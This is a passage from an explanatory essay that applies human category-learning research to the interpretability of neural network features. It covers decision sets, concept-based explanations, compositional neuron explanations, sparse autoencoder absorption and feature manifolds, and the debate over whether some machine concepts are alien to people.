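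This result is compatible with research on working memory. People can hold a familiar combination as a single chunk, but they had read these names only seconds earlier. Each named concept also appeared in only two places, and people had little to remember because the rules were on the screen. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which intermediate concepts that people could recognise sometimes made a program quicker to work through. Names may well save time once people know them, but nobody in these experiments had enough practice to test this.

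Rule length predicts some of the results. Rules with more lines and more terms are longer, and people took longer to use them. In the experiments on repeated conditions, the number of lines and the length of each clause stayed the same, so rule length predicts little change, which is what the experiments found. But rule length makes the wrong prediction when a repeated condition is given a name. Writing out a three-literal condition twice takes six literals, while defining it once and using its name twice takes five, yet people were slower with this kind of rule.

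### Tables, trees and written rules

The same classification can appear in several formats. We could give "at least two of white, square and large" as a written rule, as a table with a row for each of the eight cards, or as a tree with six end points. The category's Boolean complexity is five in all three formats, so it can't explain any difference in how well people use them.

Huysmans and colleagues compared these formats in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), using the example of deciding whether to grant credit. Inexperienced users answered questions faster, more accurately and more confidently with tables than with trees or written rules. Larger models made them slower, less confident and, unlike in the decision-set experiments, less accurate. One possible reason for the difference is that Lage and colleagues excluded everyone who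 struggled with the practice questions, and those people may have been the most likely to make mistakes with long rules.

How people use rules also depends on whether the rules are independent, as they are in a *decision set*. In a *rule list*, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so using the fifth rule means checking the first four. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec in which people described the boundary between categories faster and more accurately with decision sets than with rule lists.

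The total size of a tree can be a misleading measure of how hard it is to use. Someone classifying a single card follows one path from the top, so the length of that path matters more than the size of the tree. A tree with 1,024 end points needs ten questions per item if it is evenly balanced, but in a lopsided tree some items could need more than a thousand. Describing the whole category means reading every branch either way. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016), Piltaver and colleagues studied which properties of a tree influence how well people understand it. They criticise learning programs that treat comprehensibility as a lack of complexity, because this can produce over-simple models that are "neither accurate nor comprehensible".

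Other evidence on size is mixed. Lage and colleagues cite a study of house-price models in which longer models were harder for people to simulate, and other studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret. They note that these studies used different tasks, models and definitions of interpretability, so the results may not conflict.

The kind of information in an explanation can matter more than its length. Yeh and colleagues describe an experiment in which 50 people had to work out whether an image classifier relied on the object in a picture or on a caption printed below it. With heat maps showing which pixels mattered, only 52% of people answered correctly, about what guessing would give. With scores for the importance of each concept, people almost always answered correctly. But the scores rated exactly the two things people had to choose between, and most explanations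 involve many more concepts.

### Why 32 concepts became the limit

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens as the number of concepts in an explanation grows. Each explanation was a weighted sum of concepts. In one example, "bed" adds 4.2 points to a picture's score for "bedroom", "windowpane" adds 0.8 and "television" subtracts 0.9, so a picture with all three gets 4.1. The full explanation for "bedroom" has 37 concepts.

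The researchers recruited 125 people through Mechanical Turk. Participants marked which of the listed concepts a photograph contained, then saw scores for four possible scenes, calculated from their marks. They then guessed which scene the model would choose. The researchers used only photographs for which correct marking would give the model's choice the highest score. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

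| Explanation | People | Median time per photograph | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct predictions of the model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 25 | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, the last column shows how often the concepts people marked gave the highest score to the model's choice. As the list grew, people took longer overall but spent less time on each concept (about 2.2 seconds with eight and 1.4 seconds with 32), and they missed more of the concepts that were there. The drop of 15 points in recognition is probably real, but individual scores varied widely, and the drop from eight concepts to 16 could be due to chance. People given 32 concepts saw only five photographs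 each, because the researchers found that ten made the task too long and overwhelming.

People predicted the model's choice correctly about 64% of the time, regardless of the number of concepts. This was far better than the 25% expected from guessing, but only four or five points better than with example images. That difference is well within the margin of error for groups this small, and people took less time with the example images.

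Neither result suggests a sharp limit at 32 concepts, the maximum that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommended for explanations. The longest list in this task had 32 concepts, so the experiment can't show whether performance gets worse beyond that. The recommendation rests mainly on a separate question about preferences. Participants saw explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, along with the share of the model's choices that each one explained correctly, and picked the one they liked best. The most popular was 16 concepts (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64, which leaves about 12% for 4.

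Nearly three quarters of participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study preferred 16 or fewer concepts, so 32 is a generous maximum. These choices also depended on how much each extra concept improved accuracy in the examples shown. The participants knew little about machine learning, and the researchers acknowledge that developers looking for faults in a model might accept more complexity.

Working-memory limits of three to five items don't predict these results well. If people had needed to hold all the concepts in mind at once, even eight should have been too many, but they could check the list one concept at a time while the computer added up the points. The longer lists seem to have made people less thorough. The experiment doesn't test the much harder task of adding up 32 weights without help.

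### Forecasting how easily people will learn images

All these experiments gave people the rule or the concepts. Brett Roads and Michael Mozer returned to learning from examples in *Predicting the Ease of Human Category Learning Using Radial Basis Function Networks* (2021), the closest existing work to a measure of how hard machine concepts are to learn. They wanted to estimate, without running costly training experiments, how easy a natural image or category is to learn. Their method combines a model of category learning with an *embedding*, which gives each image a position so that similar images lie close together.

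A radial basis function network works much like the exemplar model, with similarity measured by distance in the embedding. Suppose that similarity is *e*^(−*d*) at distance *d*, and that a photograph has three neighbours of its own species at distances 1, 1 and 2, and three of another species at distances 2, 3 and 3. The similarities add up to 0.87 for its own species and 0.23 for the other, so the model gives it a 79% chance of being classified correctly. If its own species were at distances 2, 2 and 3 and the other species at 1, 1 and 2, the chance would be 27%. Averaging these chances over all the photographs gives a forecast for the whole category.

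The model avoids a major obstacle to applying rule length to photographs, because nobody has to list the images' dimensions or write a formula for the category. Its accuracy depends on whether distances in the embedding match the differences people see. If the embedding separates two butterflies that look identical to a beginner, the model will predict that the beginner can easily tell them apart.

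There are many other candidates for such a score. In *A difficulty predictor for perceptual category learning*, Rosedahl and Ashby (2019) proposed a biologically motivated measure for categories based on similarity and compared it with 12 earlier measures on four large data sets. They say that performance on these categories has long been hard to predict.

Kondapaneni, Perona and Mac Aodha (2022), in *Visual Knowledge Tracing*, predicted the answers of individual learners. In standard learning trials, with the images in random order, people learned to classify five species of butterfly, retina scans showing one of two diseases or neither, or artificial objects in three classes. The researchers trained networks on some people's answers and then predicted those of others. Models that updated their representation of each learner after every answer predicted answers better than models that did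 not.

These models need a person's earlier answers, so they can't predict in advance which category will be hard. They also assume that everyone extracts the same visual features throughout training and changes only how much weight each feature gets. Kondapaneni and colleagues call this a big assumption, though not an overly restrictive one. It would fail for a learner who began to see a new feature partway through, as people did in the experiment with the Martian cells.

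## What the findings predict about features inside networks

Psychologists designed the categories they taught people, so they knew the structure of each one. A researcher studying a network has to work out the structure of its features before predicting how hard they will be to learn. Interpretability researchers have described several kinds of feature, and most resemble category structures whose difficulty psychologists have measured.

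### Units described by logical formulas

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, wrote logical formulas for units in a network trained to recognise scenes. They used photographs in which people had labelled the pixels with 1,105 concepts, such as objects, parts and colours. For each unit they marked the pixels where its activation was in its top 0.5%. A program then searched for the combination of labels, joined by "and", "or" and "not", that best matched the marked pixels. It scored each match as

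IoU = (pixels covered by both) / (pixels covered by either)

where IoU stands for "intersection over union". The best single label averaged 0.059. Formulas of up to ten labels averaged 0.099, and longer ones added little. If a formula and a unit cover equally large areas, a score of 0.099 means that they share only 18% of that area. Someone who learned the formula perfectly would therefore still know little about when the unit is active.

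Longer formulas can correct a misleading label, though. The best single label for one unit was "bullring", but a ten-label formula showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and found four kinds:

- 50 had formulas made of related words, for example about towers or bathrooms.
- 28 seemed to detect something coherent that the labels had no word for. One had the formula "cradle or bus or fire escape" and responded to vertical rails.
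- 10 responded to a concept with part of it removed, such as "water or river, but not blue".
- 40 responded to at least some unrelated things.

Rule length doesn't distinguish these groups well, because any of them can have a long formula. The experiments on prior knowledge suggest that people would learn the first group most easily, since a theme connects its features.

Easily described units are not always the most useful ones. In the image network, accuracy was higher on inputs that activated units with well-fitting formulas (a correlation of 0.31). In a second network, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was lower on such inputs (a correlation of −0.60). Many of its well-described units had learned crude shortcuts, such as treating the word "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction.

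The usual search for formulas can also miss the best one. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, wrote a program that always finds the best formula of a given length, and found that the usual search had missed it for 9%, 23% and 39% of the units in three image networks. Average fit in one network rose only from 0.073 to 0.077, but the meaning of a formula could change. One unit's formula went from "white, and a table or sink" to "a white table, or any sink", so only a person taught the second formula would accept a steel sink.

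These searches also can't find most of the structures that psychologists have studied. According to La Rosa and Gilpin, they usually build a formula by adding one new label at a time, joined by "or", "and" or "and not". Suppose we describe four of our eight cards this way. If the formula ends in "or white", the category includes all four white cards, and if it ends in "and white", it includes only white cards. In both cases, a category of four must be exactly the white cards. Likewise, if the formula ends in "and not white", a category of four must be the black cards. The method can therefore produce Type I but none of Types II to VI, so it can't show how often units have those structures.

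La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) point out in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that most formulas also describe only a unit's strongest responses. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) divided each unit's activations into five ranges. With human labels, the average fit was 0.219 for the weakest range and 0.070 for the strongest. Weak activations probably cover more of each picture, so a broad label overlaps them more easily. La Rosa and Gilpin also replaced the human labels with labels that a segmentation program generated from a user's list of words, and the fit was about as good. A researcher who suspects that a unit detects vertical rails can therefore add that phrase to the list.

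The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts that such units represent concepts. He argues that a unit represents a concept only if it is active for instances of the concept and the network can't use the concept without it. In one network, researchers had linked as many as 37 units to airplanes. Removing units lowered accuracy on a class by only about 8% on average. If he is right, predictions about single units may not apply to the concepts the network relies on.

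### Units that respond to unrelated things

The unit described at the beginning, which is active for both cats and cars, represents the category "cat or car". People could sort pictures by this rule immediately if someone told them, because they already know what cats and cars look like. From examples alone, they would have to learn each part separately, and they might settle on "cat" and treat the cars as labeling mistakes. Most theories predict that the difficulty grows with the number of parts. Even someone who sorted perfectly could infer very little about a thing from knowing it was in the category, since cats and cars have almost nothing in common.

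Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat the set of inputs that activate a unit as a concept, so whether they call a unit mixed depends on the words people have for those inputs. They cite Cammarata's argument that units which seem mixed often detect one coherent pattern, as the vertical rails unit does. They also show that combinations of units can be more selective than single ones. If one unit is active for tigers and cars and another for tigers and boats, only tigers activate both. A person might find the category that activates both units much easier to learn than the category for either unit.

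### Why a flat boundary in the network predicts little

When a direction in a network's activation space picks out a category, the category is always linearly separable in that space, but it may not be linearly separable in the dimensions people perceive.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a single unit can pick out a category exactly only if the category's convex hull (the smallest region without dents or gaps that contains all its members) does not overlap the convex hull of everything else. The Type II rule "white or square, but not both" fails this test. If we plot each card as (colour, shape), with 1 for white and 1 for square, the members are at (1,0) and (0,1), and the other cards are at (0,0) and (1,1). The line joining the members crosses the line joining the non-members at (½, ½), so no single unit that reads colour and shape directly can separate them.

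Now suppose that an earlier layer adds a third number, *b*, which is 1 for white squares and 0 for every other card. The weighted sum

colour + shape − 2*b*

is 1 for both kinds of member and 0 for both kinds of non-member. A cut-off at ½ separates them, and the either-or rule becomes a single direction.

Mild weather can become a single direction in the same way. If cold, mild and hot days score −1, 0 and 1, no single cut-off isolates the mild ones. But if the network also computes the square of that score, mild days get 0 and the others get 1. The network can then separate both the mild days and the either-or category with a flat boundary. People would learn "mild" almost at once, but how quickly they learned the either-or rule would depend on whether they could attend to the two features separately and name them.

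A category that is easy for people can also be hard to read from a layer. Suppose a layer represents each card with only two numbers, one that is 1 for squares and one that is 1 for cards that are white or square but not both. No flat boundary in that layer can separate the white cards from the rest, even though people find that category the easiest to learn.

### Broad features with exceptions cut out

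Many researchers now study features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a long list it has learned. These features are often easier to interpret than single units, but they can fail to activate on examples they should cover, a problem called *absorption*. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, give the example of a picture of a tennis racket, which should activate both a tennis feature and a tennis racket feature. With absorption, the racket feature switches the tennis feature off. In a softer form, the tennis feature gradually weakens as the racket feature activates more strongly. They found that both forms systematically damaged the hierarchies in sparse autoencoders trained on images.

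A tennis feature that does not activate on rackets follows the rule "tennis, but not rackets". This rule has only two literals and is easy to apply once stated, but it is hard to discover from examples. If 20 of 100 tennis pictures show a racket, the rule "tennis" is right for the other 80, so a learner has little reason to look further. A researcher who names the feature from the inputs that activate it has even less reason to, because none of those inputs shows a racket. Even the bug learners, who had feedback on every trial, got the exceptions wrong at first.

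The gap may come from the autoencoder rather than the network it describes. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two language-embedding models. Some broad features became harder to find as the autoencoders grew, then reappeared in still larger ones. So a person who carefully learned the exceptions might be learning a side effect of the autoencoder's size.

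### Concepts spread along a curve

Other concepts vary continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined how the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, ages, temperatures and colours. Similar values lay close together on smooth curves or curved surfaces, called *manifolds*, and the days formed a loop. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's output also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses this arrangement.

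A small group of autoencoder features can represent such a curve together, or each feature can cover a short stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders mix the two, dividing some stretches more finely than necessary and covering others several times. A feature that responds to temperatures between 18 and 23 degrees, for example, would be easy to learn because people already understand temperature. But memorising 20 such features one by one would be a poor way to learn about temperature.

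Colour would be harder to learn than temperature. Hue and saturation are integral dimensions, so a learner can't easily ignore one of them, and people may have to learn a region of colour space by comparing it with colours they remember. An unfamiliar scale is harder still. Someone who sees only separate pieces of it might think they are unrelated categories rather than parts of one dimension.

The table gives a prediction for each kind of feature, assuming that people can perceive the properties involved.

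| Feature | Closest structure in the learning experiments | If someone states the rule | If people see only labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several things with a common theme | Family resemblance with a theme | Easy | Fairly easy |
| Several unrelated things | List of alternatives | Easy for two or three familiar things | Hard, and harder with each alternative |
| Either-or of two properties | Type II | Easy | Moderate if people can attend to each property separately, otherwise hard |
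| Broad concept with exceptions | One-feature rule with exceptions | Easy for a few exceptions | Broad rule quickly, exceptions slowly or never |
| Stretch of a familiar scale | Range on one dimension | Easy | Easy, apart from the exact limits |

The prediction in the row on exceptions is the safest, because people in many experiments found an approximate rule and stopped there. The prediction in the row on either-or rules is the least certain, because Type II's place in the order of difficulty varied between experiments.

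### When people and networks have different primitives

All these predictions depend on how complex a feature is when described using concepts people already have. A network may use different *primitives*, the basic features from which it builds the others. A concept with a short description in the network's primitives can have a long one in ours, and vice versa.

The vertical rails unit is a good example. Imagine eight objects, one for each combination of having vertical rails, having wheels and being found indoors.

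| | Rails | No rails |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels, indoors | Hospital bed | Office chair |
| Wheels, outdoors | Bus | Car |
| No wheels, indoors | Cradle | Sofa |
| No wheels, outdoors | Fire escape | Tree |

If one vocabulary has only the names of the eight objects and the other has only "rails", "wheels" and "indoors", either is enough to identify every object. But ranking categories by length, meaning the number of literals in a category's shortest formula, gives a different order in each vocabulary.

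| Category | Length in object names | Length in properties |
|---|---|---|
| Cradle | 1 | 3 |
| Bus and car | 2 | 2 |
| Hospital bed, bus, cradle, fire escape | 4 | 1 |
| Bus, cradle, office chair, tree | 4 | 10 |

When categories are described by object names, the cradle is the simplest category. When they are described by properties, the cradle takes three literals ("rails and indoors and not wheels"), whereas the group of four objects with rails takes only one. The category of objects with an even number of the three properties has the structure of Type VI, but described by object names, it is no more complex than the group with rails.

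People have both vocabularies, so they would find the third category easy once they noticed the rails. Mu and Andreas's labels lacked a word for rails, so the formula looked like a list of unrelated objects. If the common property were instead a fine texture that people never notice, the network would still need only one literal, but people would have to memorise a list that kept growing as new objects appeared.

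If a feature has a short rule made of properties that people can see and name, we can be fairly confident that they can learn it. A long rule is weaker evidence that they can't, because the researcher may lack the right word, as people did for what distinguishes male chicks from female ones.

Peng and colleagues give a reason to expect some shared primitives. Suppose someone sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents a single word for the pair. The word saves effort until they need to describe a tree on its own, which takes a second word to cancel the pavement. They would do better with separate words for "tree" and "pavement". Peng and colleagues prove a version of this for networks. If a network builds its representations from a few features at a time, and those features occur in enough combinations, then any smaller set of features that works as well must use at least twice as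 many features to describe some inputs.

Their experiments partly support the theory. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features also appeared in every larger autoencoder they trained. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. Each comparison was between autoencoders trained on the same model, so the results show that a model's features can be stable but not that people have the same ones.

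### Similar categories with different typical members

Comparisons with human judgments give mixed results. Chen Shani and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models group things into categories much as people do but barely reflect which members people find typical. In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak repeated the comparison using sparse autoencoders. They used people's ratings, mostly from studies in the 1970s, of how typical items such as hawks and penguins are of their category. They measured how similar a model's representations of two words were, either directly or by counting the autoencoder features the words shared.

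Sorting the words by similarity produced groups that matched human categories better than chance. Within a category, the similarity ranking was almost unrelated to how typical people rated each word. The autoencoder features did no better than the model's own activations on either test.

Bolik and colleagues also put adjectives in front of a noun, as in "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features for "shovel" should stay active. But some switched off, and the changes in the active features did not match people's judgments of how much the concept had changed.

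If the same is true of other models, people may be able to learn which items a network groups together but misjudge which are central to the group. A researcher who teaches a concept using the inputs that most strongly activate a feature may then be showing learners odd examples. The main test used a small model, Gemma 3 270M, though results for other models are also reported. The test also measured only the similarity between words, and a model might rate typicality much as people do if asked directly.

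### Are some machine concepts beyond human reach?

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, championed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, is that very different minds will settle on many of the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. On this view, a network that learns about forests will need something like our concept of a tree. The agreement on category boundaries fits this hypothesis, and so does the fact that languages around the world have words for many of the same things, such as rivers and knees. The evidence on typicality fits less well, although the hypothesis needn't mean that concepts will match in every detail. Because language models learn from text that people wrote, their agreement with us is weaker evidence than it would be from a network that had never seen human language.

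Freiesleben is more doubtful. He thinks networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, partly because changes too small for people to see can make a network mistake a panda for a gibbon. Some of the patterns involved are reliable, like a texture that is typical of sweaters, but people don't use them. He speculates that there are probably many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do. He leaves open whether people could understand them. By his definition, a concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so the set of human concepts can grow, as it has with "smartphone" in the last hundred years.

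Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish concepts that people don't yet have from *alien concepts*, which people could not understand even with good explanations. Under their *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, people can understand everything important about how a network behaves if the network belongs to a suitable class of intelligence and they have plenty of time, good explanations, and tools for memory and thinking. In a weaker version, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true, but they do argue that interpretability research depends on the weaker version.

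The learning experiments give the conjecture some support. As the odd-even rule showed, a good explanation can let people use a category that is too complex to grasp in one judgment. The experiments also show that working step by step takes time. A doctor or trader who must decide quickly may not have enough, so a concept can be understandable in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense and still be useless to them.

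The conjecture is also hard to test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have not yet defined the class of intelligence it covers, and "sufficient time" has no limit. If a thousand hours of teaching failed, a supporter could say that the explanation was poor or that the learner needed more time.

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people need new words to understand AI, because machines have some concepts that existing words don't name. In the rails example, someone who knows that "railed" covers the hospital bed, the bus, the cradle and the fire escape can use one word instead of four. The word may also make them look for the common property and recognise it in an object they haven't seen before.

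However, a new word doesn't enable people to perceive what a category's members have in common, and if they can't perceive it, the word is only a name for a list. Newly named concepts also slowed people down in the experiments with decision sets, so people would probably need practice before a new word saved them any effort. The most useful words would name patterns that people could learn to see.

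Many of the concepts that researchers have found so far don't need new words. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are especially good at finding concepts that researchers didn't know to look for. Most of their examples have ordinary descriptions, such as speeches in Congress that criticise a lack of progress. The researchers hadn't known that these concepts mattered, but they understood them immediately. This is encouraging for people who hope to learn from networks, but it is weak evidence against alien concepts. Because the usual procedure asks a language model to describe what the inputs have in common, it will tend to describe patterns that have no name poorly or wrongly.

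Teaching experiments could help settle the dispute. Researchers could choose features that a network needs for accurate predictions but that nobody can describe. They could then teach learners a new word for each feature, using many examples and feedback, over weeks instead of minutes. If learners could eventually sort new cases and explain the pattern to someone else, the concept would become human by Freiesleben's definition. If they stayed at chance on many features, Explanatory Optimism would be harder to believe, although this would not prove that the concepts were alien.
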